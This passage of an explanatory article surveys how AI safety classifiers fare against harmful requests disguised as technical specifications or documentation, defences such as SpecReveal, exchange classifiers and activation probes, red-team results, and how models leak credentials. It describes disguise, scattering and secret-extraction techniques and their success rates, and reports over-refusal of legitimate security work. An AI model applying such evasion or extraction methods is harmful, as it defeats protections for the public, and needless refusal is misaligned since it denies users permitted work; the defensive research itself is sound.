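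She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions that guards tend to block by mistake. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, and this time two-thirds of the changes were corrections. In both tests, encyclopaedic text made the guards more likely to answer "safe". The researchers suggest that guards may associate informative prose with harmless content, or may default to "safe" when a prompt becomes complicated.

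Either tendency would help someone who hides a request in a document, but this study did not test disguised requests. It placed the harmful question openly next to the passages, which came from Wikipedia rather than API references. The result is more directly relevant to coding assistants that add project documentation to users' prompts, since it suggests that a guard checking the whole prompt will miss more harmful requests than one checking only the user's words.

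Simple remedies did little. Giving the most stable guard more computation for reasoning made it change its verdict about half a percentage point less often. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the changes for three of the five, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes went in the wrong direction.

Although neutral text dilutes the evidence of harm, surrounding text can help detection when it reveals intent. Kang and colleagues compared single messages with whole conversations and found that most guards did better on conversations, by over five points of F1 on average in code and cybersecurity. They attribute this to the extra evidence of intent in a conversation.

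### One hundred malicious specifications

Chen and colleagues, whose specifications nearly eliminated refusals in five small models, also tested whether classifiers could catch such requests. They combined 100 of the 160 malicious specifications their framework had produced for o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, with 100 harmless, human-checked programming requests from the same areas of work.

WildGuard caught 27 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flagged 25 of the harmless requests. It flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, so its verdict was of very little use in telling malicious requests from harmless ones. In tests by Kang and colleagues, WildGuard caught 86% of harmful cybersecurity items. Although the two studies used different material, the contrast suggests that WildGuard can detect this category of harm but often misses it in a specification.

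o4-mini, a capable general-purpose model, did far better. When the researchers asked it to judge the original requests, it caught 90 and wrongly flagged 12, so the disguise had not hidden the harm from a model whose only task was to look for it.

When its task was to write the code, o4-mini had refused only 46 of the full 160 specifications (29%), although only 53 of the 160 produced a working malicious program. As a judge, it flagged 90% of the sampled specifications, so it could evidently recognise harm in many requests that it had answered.

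Two existing techniques also did well with o4-mini as the judge. One, Spotlighting, puts markers around the request and tells the judge to treat everything inside them as data, not instructions. It caught 94 attacks and wrongly flagged 14 harmless requests. The other, Erase-and-Check, repeats the check on copies of the request with random parts removed. It caught 90 attacks and wrongly flagged 12 harmless requests, the same as a single reading of the original request.

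### Restating the request in plain language

Chen and colleagues propose a defence called SpecReveal, which translates a request out of its technical form before judging it. It works in four steps:

1. A helper model reads the request and describes in ordinary language what the finished program would do.
2. A judge gives one risk score to the original request and another to the description.
3. The system keeps the higher of the two scores.
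4. It rejects the request if that score reaches a high threshold, sends it for review if the score falls between a medium threshold and the high one, and otherwise lets it pass.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.8. A specification for a program that secretly copies files might score 0.3 in its original form and 0.9 after the helper describes what the program does, so the system rejects it. A harmless request for a backup tool might rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and go to review, because a plain description of copying files to another machine sounds a little suspicious.

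The defence works without retraining the protected model or accessing its internals, but it adds three model calls to every request, one for the description and two for the scores.

Taking the higher score means the system acts if either version looks dangerous. The researchers call this the union. An alternative, the intersection, rejects a request only if both versions look dangerous. The table shows how many attacks out of 100 each of four judges caught, and how many harmless requests out of 100 each wrongly flagged.

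| What the system acts on | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request only | 15 / 0 | 46 / 13 | 97 / 37 | 90 / 12 |
| Description only | 35 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 93 / 49 | 88 / 18 |
| Either one (union) | 40 / 0 | 71 / 13 | 100 / 49 | 98 / 21 |
| Both (intersection) | 10 / 0 | 38 / 0 | 90 / 37 | 80 / 9 |

With o4-mini as the judge, the union caught 98 attacks, the most of any method with this judge. But o4-mini had already caught 90 from the original requests, so adding the description caught eight more attacks and produced nine more false positives. The description alone did slightly worse than the original alone, with 88 attacks caught and 18 requests wrongly flagged. The union caught more because the judge missed mostly different attacks in the two versions, ten in the original and 12 in the description, with only two missed in both.

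Spotlighting caught four more attacks than the plain reading and added two false positives, using a single call to the judge. The difference between its 94 and the union's 98 could be chance in a sample this size, so it is hard to say whether the description is worth the extra calls when the judge is already capable.

The description helped the two weakest judges more. Llama 3 caught 40 attacks instead of 15, and Mistral caught 71 instead of 46, with no extra false positives. A weak judge may detect harm in plain language that it misses in a specification, whereas a perfect judge would gain nothing, because everything in the description comes from the original request. A weak judge's gain must also depend on how well the helper model interpreted the request.

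Even so, the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. Depending on the judge, the union caught anywhere from 40 attacks with no false positives to 100 attacks with 49 false positives. Llama 3 with the full defence did far worse than o4-mini judging only the original request.

WildGuard's special training as a guard gave it no advantage here. It is built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and a general-purpose Mistral model of the same size did better on the original requests, catching 46 and wrongly flagging 13. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two models had different instructions and may have come from different releases.

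Ray also found that results depended on the judge in a different task. The judges scored 123 pairs in which an agent took the same action, once on the user's instructions and once on instructions from an untrusted source. A judge with 0.5 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in every pair. One with 3 billion scored the unauthorised version higher in 15 pairs and scored both the same in the other 108. One with 7 billion scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs.

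However, a larger model does not always detect more. Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 are similar in size, but one caught 97 specifications and the other caught 15. Kang and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 score (0.485) than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.423). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smaller version's recall and F1 scores imply a precision of about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve on a test where half of the items were harmful.

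### False alarms on honest specifications

To measure how often the defence wrongly flags harmless requests, Chen and colleagues had o4-mini judge the 104 harmless specifications and 104 harmless plain requests that none of the five small models had refused. The union wrongly flagged 17.3% of the specifications and 19.2% of the plain requests, while the intersection flagged 1.9% and 3.9%.

The technical format did not cause extra false alarms with this judge or with Spotlighting, which wrongly flagged 10.6% of the specifications and 17.3% of the ordinary requests. Erase-and-Check did much worse, wrongly flagging about a third of both, apparently because removing parts of a harmless text can leave fragments that look suspicious.

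Another judge, Qwen2.5-Coder, caught 97 attacks from the original requests but also flagged 83.7% of the harmless specifications. A developer who looked only at the number of attacks caught might choose it for a coding assistant and find that it blocked most of the real documents people sent.

False alarms also depended on the kind of work. Of the union's 21 false positives, 19 came from 25 of the 100 harmless requests, in the two groups that the researchers paired with trojans and with miscellaneous malware. These were mostly tasks such as managing a network, running a program in the background or restarting it after a reboot. Malware does those things too, so describing the task in plainer words doesn't make it look harmless. The false alarm rate would probably be far above 21% for an assistant used by system administrators, and far below it for one used by web designers.

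### When one request in a thousand is malicious

Half of the requests in the main test were attacks, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Suppose that a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and that each method keeps the rates it had in the test. The union catches 98 of the malicious requests, but it also flags 21% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 20,979. Of its 21,077 flags, 98 are correct, which is fewer than one in 200.

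| Method | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 27 | 24,975 | 0.11% |
| o4-mini, original request | 90 | 11,988 | 0.75% |
| o4-mini, Spotlighting | 94 | 13,986 | 0.67% |
| o4-mini, union | 98 | 20,979 | 0.46% |
| o4-mini, intersection | 80 | 8,991 | 0.88% |

WildGuard's flags are right 0.11% of the time. Picking requests at random would be right 0.1% of the time.

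At such rates, none of these methods could reasonably block requests automatically. The union would turn away about one honest user in five to stop 98 attacks. Human review would also take a lot of work, about 350 hours for the 21,077 flagged requests at one minute each.

The lower false-positive rates on harmless specifications help only a little. If the intersection wrongly flagged 1.9% of all harmless requests, about 4% of its flags would be right, and it would still miss 20 of the 100 attacks. The 1.9% is uncertain because it comes from two specifications out of 104, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

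For half of its flags to be right, the union could wrongly flag only 98 of the 99,900 harmless requests, or about 0.1%. Anthropic's figures for its later classifiers suggest that rates this low are possible for some harms, but a test with 100 harmless requests is too small to establish one. A detector that wrongly flagged none of the 100 could still have an actual false-positive rate of nearly 3%. Showing that the rate was probably below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless requests without a mistake.

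A flag can still be useful if it leads to something milder than a refusal. The union flags about 21,000 of 100,000 requests, including nearly all of the attacks, so a service could run a slower and more accurate check on only those. One option is an exchange classifier, which can also use the model's answer as evidence.

The order of the checks matters. If o4-mini judged every original request and the system then described and rescored only the flagged ones, it would save much computing. But it would flag only the requests that both checks flag, as the intersection does, and miss the eight attacks that only the description revealed. Putting WildGuard first would be worse, because 73 of the 100 attacks would never reach the better check.

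### Attackers who adapt

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on attacks from their own framework, all of which were specifications for malicious programs built on the same basic structure. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 96.88%, which would fit 155 of the 160 specifications, but the experiment gives 98%. Neither figure shows how well the defence would detect a harmful runbook or a specification that someone else wrote.

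The framework had revised each specification for up to three rounds, stopping early if a judging model called it safe, so the defence caught requests that had already been through one kind of filter. But the framework did not revise them against SpecReveal itself. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for wording that the helper model describes as something innocent. The helper reads text that the attacker wrote, so it might be misled in the same ways as any other model. The researchers leave adaptive attackers to future work.

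Tests of other checks suggest that attackers who adapt could evade detection much more often. Ray added the same short passage to each of AgentDojo's 35 attacker goals and scored them again with 11 judges. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges, and Gemma 2's rose from 23% to 80%. Results for the other three, including two Claude models, were inconclusive. Ray did not tailor the passage to any one judge, so a determined attacker might do better.

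Kang and colleagues did test adaptive attacks. They started with harmful examples that five of the best guards had all caught, then used automated methods to add text that would get the examples past the guards. Granite Guardian 5B then missed 93% of them, while WildGuard missed only 20%, the lowest rate of the five. But WildGuard caught just 27 of the 100 malicious specifications, so a guard can resist text added to a harmful request and still fail when the whole request takes another form.

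## Reviewing the answer together with the request

An attacker can keep rewriting a request until a prompt classifier lets it through. The answer is harder to disguise, because an attacker who wants operational instructions needs steps or code that work. A check on the answer can test for that content directly, even if the prompt classifier missed the request and the model didn't refuse it.

### What the answer adds

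In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts. Another model then labelled 41,944 exchanges by whether the answer complied with a malicious request. On a sample of 1,050, its labels matched one human annotator's 95% of the time and the other's 93%.

The prompts' original labels matched the new ones only 50.46% of the time. The original labels marked 53% of the prompts as malicious, but only 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, and 18 got one from all seven.

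These figures exaggerate how often a prompt classifier would be wrong. By the paper's counts, 2,658 of the 3,178 "malicious" prompts came from collections where the label means prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions. Such a prompt may not ask for anything harmful, so a harmless answer to it doesn't show that the original label was wrong.

In a better test, Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with their answers, then tested them with and without the answers. Four had a precision of 46% to 49% on the prompt alone and 58% to 64% with the answer. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, was almost useless without the answer, but with it caught 88% of the harmful exchanges at 75% precision. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better on prompts alone than these did.

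With only the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their score on the whole answer, using a measure that combines precision and recall, so a system could often stop a harmful answer early. The classifiers probably do well this early because the opening words usually show whether a model is refusing. A harmful runbook may take longer to recognise, since runbooks tend to begin with a title, a description and a list of tools whatever their purpose.

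Existing guards vary a lot in how well they do this task. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compiles published F1 scores for four guards on six collections of answers. WildGuard had the highest average, at 0.814, and ShieldGemma the lowest, at 0.623. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.898 on one collection and 0.452 on another, so a guard that does well on one kind of answer may do poorly on another.

### Answers that depend on the request

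"Mix the two and leave the result overnight" could be the last line of a bread recipe or of instructions for making something dangerous. An output classifier processes only the answer, so it cannot distinguish between them. An attacker can exploit this by getting the model to write an answer that looks harmless without the request.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were vulnerable to disguised answers because one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer without it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public trial in which 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get past them. Four people got detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across the questions. Disguising the answer from the output classifier was among the most successful approaches.

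*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that later tests exposed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, such as a codebase, so that the prompt classifier missed it. They could also get the model to answer in terms whose real meaning was clear only from the request. Each classifier examined either the request or the answer, but the exchange was harmful only when the two were taken together.

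Whether a technical document is acceptable can depend on its context, even when nobody has disguised anything. Instructions for turning off a server's logs are routine if the server is one's own test machine, but suspicious if it belongs to someone else. Context also shows whether a value in a sample configuration file is invented or real, as with the online shop's discount code.

### Scoring the exchange as the model writes

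Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the model answers. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens (words or parts of words, not secret access tokens) together with the prompt and everything written so far. If the score gets too high, the system stops the answer.

The classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that the company had already trained to judge prompts. It needed no extra training to judge exchanges. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system needed 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers.

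Anthropic paid outside testers to attack both systems. They tried to find one strategy that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much of the key information as an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

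The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours to find on average, by the testers' estimates. Only one strategy worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

### Two stages

The next version used the two-stage arrangement described earlier, in which only the second classifier can refuse. The first classifier, about a third the size of the second, screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to the second.

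Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the exchange classifier's compute use by a factor of 5.4. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to process every exchange. To save more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

### A probe on the model's activations

The hidden states that a model computes as it reads and writes are also called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input, so it doesn't need to process the text again. For each token, Anthropic's probe calculates a probability that the exchange is harmful:

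p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is a list of the activations for that token from all of the model's layers, W is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b to get a score z. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 becoming 0.5. Anthropic set W and b by training the probe on labelled exchanges.

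A single token can get a high score by accident, and acting on it would cut off a harmless answer. During training, the probe therefore averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens before calculating the probability:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is −1.375, which gives a probability of about 20%, whereas the single token alone would give above 99.9%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is about 88%. The probe therefore responds more to a run of suspicious tokens than to one spike. In live use, Anthropic replaces this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then only has to store one number between tokens.

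Training is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful runbook may open with a page of harmless material, and a simple training method would train the probe to associate that page with harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to e raised to the power of its average score, so a position averaging 2 counts about 148 times as much as one averaging −3. Training then penalises the probe very little for rating the opening page harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

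The probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The classifier also worked well on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, nearly matching one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point. This may understate the harm, because a user whose ten-step procedure is stopped at step eight may already have the first seven steps.

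In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. For example, if the probe gives 2, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives −4, which suggests no harm, the combined score is −0.7. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

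### How much the red-teaming shows

The table compares the four versions. Computing cost is relative to the separate classifiers, which are set at 100.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
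| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, and Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is less certain, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the rate for the separate classifiers, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries on average, but two or fewer about one time in five by chance. If the final system were only as secure as the two-stage version, they would still have found no more than one about half the time. The uncertainty is really greater, because one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions partway through the series.

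Anthropic measured the final system's 0.05% refusal rate over a month of real traffic, recording the system's decisions without acting on them. Most of the improvement on the original classifiers' 0.38% came earlier, when Anthropic's later version of the separate classifiers reduced refusals to 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had not found one for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similar experts might well find one for the final system.

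These tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well the method detects malware or leaked credentials. Relatively few people have an ordinary reason to ask for detailed help with such weapons, while programmers and security staff constantly ask for things an attacker might also want.

Disguise can make a model's answers worse, which gives some protection even when a classifier fails. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that split up the request and obscured the answer. When asked normally, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It scored 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other.

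Documentation framing may not reduce accuracy in the same way. Models are trained on a great deal of technical documentation and write it well, so a runbook might be at least as accurate as an ordinary explanation. Nobody seems to have tested this inference. The study of malicious specifications, for instance, did not compare the accuracy of its answers with the accuracy of answers to plain requests.

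### Probes for cyber attacks

Google has tried a similar approach for cybersecurity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyber attacks. They studied only prompts and left answers to later work, but their results show how much harder cybersecurity is.

The table compares a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as a judge.

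| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks written into a narrative missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

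The simple probe missed nearly every attack that the researchers placed among whole code repositories, because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over a very long text. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. This matters for documentation because a harmful passage may be a small part of a long manual.

The selected probe flagged harmless security requests about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ratio was 47 to 1. The researchers had chosen harmless requests that resembled attacks, so the rates for everyday security work are probably lower. They also set the probe's threshold to tolerate some of these mistakes, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as one on a harmless security request.

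Combining the selected probe with the judge again worked better than using either alone. Sending the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the overall error, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Narrative disguises remained a problem for every method that kept false alarms low.

### Judging a text by what it enables

A classifier that reads the whole exchange still needs a rule for deciding what is harmful. The format and the user's stated purpose are both poor guides. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to copy apparent credential files from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, though the requested actions were identical.

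Linder and colleagues, most of them from the AI security company Irregular, suggest ignoring the stated purpose and rating each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

An answer's completeness is the share of the attack it supplies. In one series of examples, a user asks a model to scan a private codebase. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and listing its security weaknesses contributes a little. Writing code to exploit those weaknesses supplies the main technical part, and finding other systems to run it against completes most of the attack. All four answers could appear under the same heading in a runbook.

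The risk of a request also depends on its target. Linder and colleagues compared two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a particular company's network devices. Both requests fall into the same category in three established classifications of cyber attacks. The security experts who rated them judged the Windows request low-risk and quite common, because administrators do this regularly. They judged the network device request medium-risk and uncommon, partly because malicious software is harder to detect on such devices.

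Specificity is closely related to completeness. A general account of how ransomware spreads may help a manager decide what to protect, but an attacker would still have to do nearly all the work. Instructions that name the exact software version, commands and settings leave the attacker much less to do.

These properties are easier to judge after the model has answered. Linder and colleagues rate a request assuming the model will answer it fully and correctly, but models often don't. Mistral, for example, gave many broken answers to malicious specifications. An exchange classifier can rate what the model wrote and use the request to work out what the target is.

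The approach has not yet become a working detector. Human experts assigned the ratings, and Linder and colleagues leave automatic rating to later work, so there are no error rates to compare with those of other methods. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much expertise an answer required, and their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request depended on where they had worked. An attacker could also split a project into many small requests, each contributing little by itself.

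### The honest security runbook

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to test its network, and the firm asks a model for a runbook. The runbook might be word for word the same as an intruder's. Both would name the hospital's systems, whose failure could endanger patients, and list every step in order, with the exact commands.

The difference is that the hospital has agreed to the test, in a contract that the classifier can't see. The firm could mention the contract in its request, but so could the intruder. Linder and colleagues therefore disregard such claims and consider how common a request is among legitimate users. But as they acknowledge, rarity is only weak evidence of malice, because administrators do some necessary jobs only once a year.

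A developer therefore has to choose which mistake to make more often. The strictest policy that Linder and colleagues outline allows a request only if the risk is low and the benefit to defenders is at least moderate, so it would block the hospital's testers. A policy loose enough to help them would also help the intruder, unless the developer has some other way to tell the two apart.

A partial answer can make either mistake less harmful. The model could explain how to find and repair the weaknesses but leave out the code that exploits them. That would be enough for much defensive work, though not for a tester who has to show that an attack would succeed.

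### Monitoring, human review and accounts

OpenAI's recent safeguards combine several of these ideas. Its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes new activation classifiers for sensitive subjects. The security vendor NeuralTrust says these can pause an answer while a separate check runs to determine whether to block it. NeuralTrust also describes a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology and a slower model checks whether the answer breaks the rules.

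OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Some of that activity may be legitimate work, so this doesn't mean the safeguards stop ten times as many attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users, and lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of every session in which the model uses tools. Inside the company, the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. It is meant to catch the model acting outside its instructions, not to review harmful requests from users, though the same kind of alert could serve both purposes. OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests without the model's production classifiers, so the results measure refusal, not how accurately the classifiers judge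 answers.

Human review is practical only if earlier checks leave few enough cases. At the final Anthropic system's rate of 0.05%, a service with a million queries a day would have 500 flagged exchanges to read, which would take a little over eight hours at one minute each. A person reading the hospital runbook would lack the same evidence as the classifier, but could ask the firm for proof of its contract.

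Reviewing a whole account can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single exchange. After its public trial, Anthropic suggested investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. It later used a similar measure in its research, counting only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5% to exclude people who had joined the bounty programme for other reasons. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

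This could also catch the honest security tester. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 200 harmless requests would almost certainly have at most one flagged. At the 6.71% rate that Google's selected probe showed on harmless security requests, about 13 would be flagged, putting the account over Anthropic's 5% line. Repeated flags may show only that a person does the kind of work the classifier is less accurate on.

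Developers can deal with some of these cases by checking who the user is. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme vets people who defend computer systems, who then get fewer classifier refusals when they do authorised work such as analysing malware and testing repairs. The programme still blocks activity such as credential theft. Vetting gives developers evidence about the user that isn't in the request or the answer. However, it doesn't establish that a target's owner has agreed to a test, and an attacker who took over a vetted account would get the same access.

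## How documentation draws credentials out of models and agents

Vetting users addresses the risk that the person asking is an attacker, but a credential can also reach an honest user who only wants a sample configuration file. As with the online shop's discount code, the file itself may not show whether a value in it is real. That depends on where the model got the value, and there are three possibilities:

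- Someone gave it to the model, in the system prompt, a user's message or a document retrieved for the conversation.
- The model memorised it from its training data.
- An agent found it in a file or service that it can open.

A configuration file or setup guide suits all three because it has a credential field that the model must fill. The model can use an obvious placeholder, an invented string with the right length and characters, or a string it has seen. Services usually generate keys at random, so a well-made fake may differ from a real key only in that the service rejects it. A checker therefore needs evidence from outside the answer, and the available evidence depends on the source.

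### Secrets in instructions and conversations

A company that puts a database's address and password in its assistant's system prompt takes the same risk as the online shop. If a customer asks for a sample connection file, the real address would make the file more useful than an invented one, and the model may copy the password along with the address.

Nothing in a model's design firmly prevents it from revealing credentials. The system prompt, the user's messages and any retrieved documents reach the model as one stream of text, and training has to teach it which parts take priority. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested how often that priority fails in 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An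 AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk the model into revealing it. An attempt counted as successful only if the exact code appeared in an answer.

The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. A model counted after one success, however many attempts it took, so 82% is not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers had discarded 17 of the other 67 models and still listed 50 as pending, so the study doesn't identify any model as secure. Because the figure combines every technique they used, it also can't show how well documentation framing works.

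The code was meaningless, and the system prompt did not present it as a password or an API key. A model might be less likely to reveal a labelled database password, or it might be more likely to reveal one in a file where a password belongs. Serpa and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. It found 92.2% of them vulnerable to attempts to extract those instructions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes security guidance, tells developers not to keep API keys, database credentials or connection strings in a system prompt.

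A company can recognise this kind of leak more easily than the others because it knows what it put in the prompt and can search the model's answers for that exact text. The shop, for example, could search for its discount code.

Users also give models secrets, for instance when they paste in a configuration file that needs fixing. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of coding conversations for strings that resembled API keys. Some were plainly placeholders, with words such as "password" or a repeated pattern, while others looked random. The researchers inspected 209 conversations by hand and found real secrets in 111. The user had supplied the secret in 84 of those, which contained only 34 distinct keys because some people sent the same prompt several times. Some keys were still in use, so the researchers did not publish them.

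A person who pastes a key into a conversation already knows it, so the danger in a model repeating it is that the conversation may later be shared with a colleague, saved in a log or used to train a future model.

### Credentials memorised from training data

Developers train models on large amounts of public code, some of which contains working keys. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2019 that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories. During training, a model learns to predict a key in the same way as the code around it. General knowledge of programming doesn't help it predict a random string, so it can reproduce a key only by memorising it. Memorisation is more likely if the same key appears many times, as it would if people copied an example between projects.

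Setup code is especially likely to make a model reproduce such a key. According to earlier work summarised in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026), memorised text may resurface when a prompt closely matches the text that preceded it in training. The lines that connect a program to a popular service are nearly the same in every project, so a developer who writes them and lets the model continue may unintentionally recreate the context in which the model saw someone else's key.

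*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on code-completion tools, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. The researchers took files from GitHub that contained credentials, removed the credentials and had the tools fill the gaps. They tested six tools, using 900 prompts that covered 18 types of secret. GitHub Copilot made 8,127 suggestions, and about a third of them (2,702) contained a plausible secret, not counting values that looked like samples.

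A plausible secret may not be real. In limited checks, Huang and colleagues found two working keys in the tool's output, both of them examples that the payments company Stripe had published in its official API documentation for anyone to use. Even a working key may therefore be harmless, so a checker would also need to know whether the owner meant to keep it private. The tools have changed a great deal since, and the numbers are now of historical interest.

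In a more recent controlled experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave three small open-weight models extra training on code containing 100 keys from each of five companies. They then tried to recover the keys using only the models' answers. Asking directly recovered an average of 28 to 44 keys out of 100, depending on the model, and their own method recovered 35 to 49. With that method, they recovered 56 to 65 of the Google keys but only 6 to 17 of the OpenAI keys.

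Most of the candidate keys were invented. Under the most favorable conditions, the genuine share ranged from about 2% for OpenAI keys to 24% for Google keys. The researchers also designed statistical tests to reject invented keys by their appearance, but in one experiment these raised the genuine share only from 6.2% to 6.9%. Attackers who can't tell which keys are real have to try them all. Defenders will also get many false alarms if they judge strings by their appearance.

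These models had just trained on a small set of examples that each contained a key, which makes memorisation much more likely than if a key appeared once in a vast collection. The test on deployed models avoids this problem, but it is very small. Zhao and colleagues show six keys, three from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. GitHub searches found a public match for each key. The researchers did not try the keys, for ethical reasons.

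A match is good evidence that a model did not invent the key, since a random string of that length would almost never match by chance. It doesn't show that the key still worked or had ever been private. The six keys are examples reported without a count of failed attempts, so nobody can use them to calculate how often an ordinary request would produce a real key.

A model that has memorized a credential from a public GitHub file can still repeat it after the owner deletes the file. The copy is dangerous unless the owner has also cancelled the key, and many owners don't. The security company GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

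Model developers can reduce memorisation by cleaning the training data. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends scanning the data for credentials before training. It also suggests adding noise during training, so that no single item has much influence on the model. It advises programmers to keep credentials out of public code by storing them in configuration files or a dedicated secrets store. This keeps the credentials out of training data, but a coding agent may still be able to open the configuration files.

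### How real keys get into setup files

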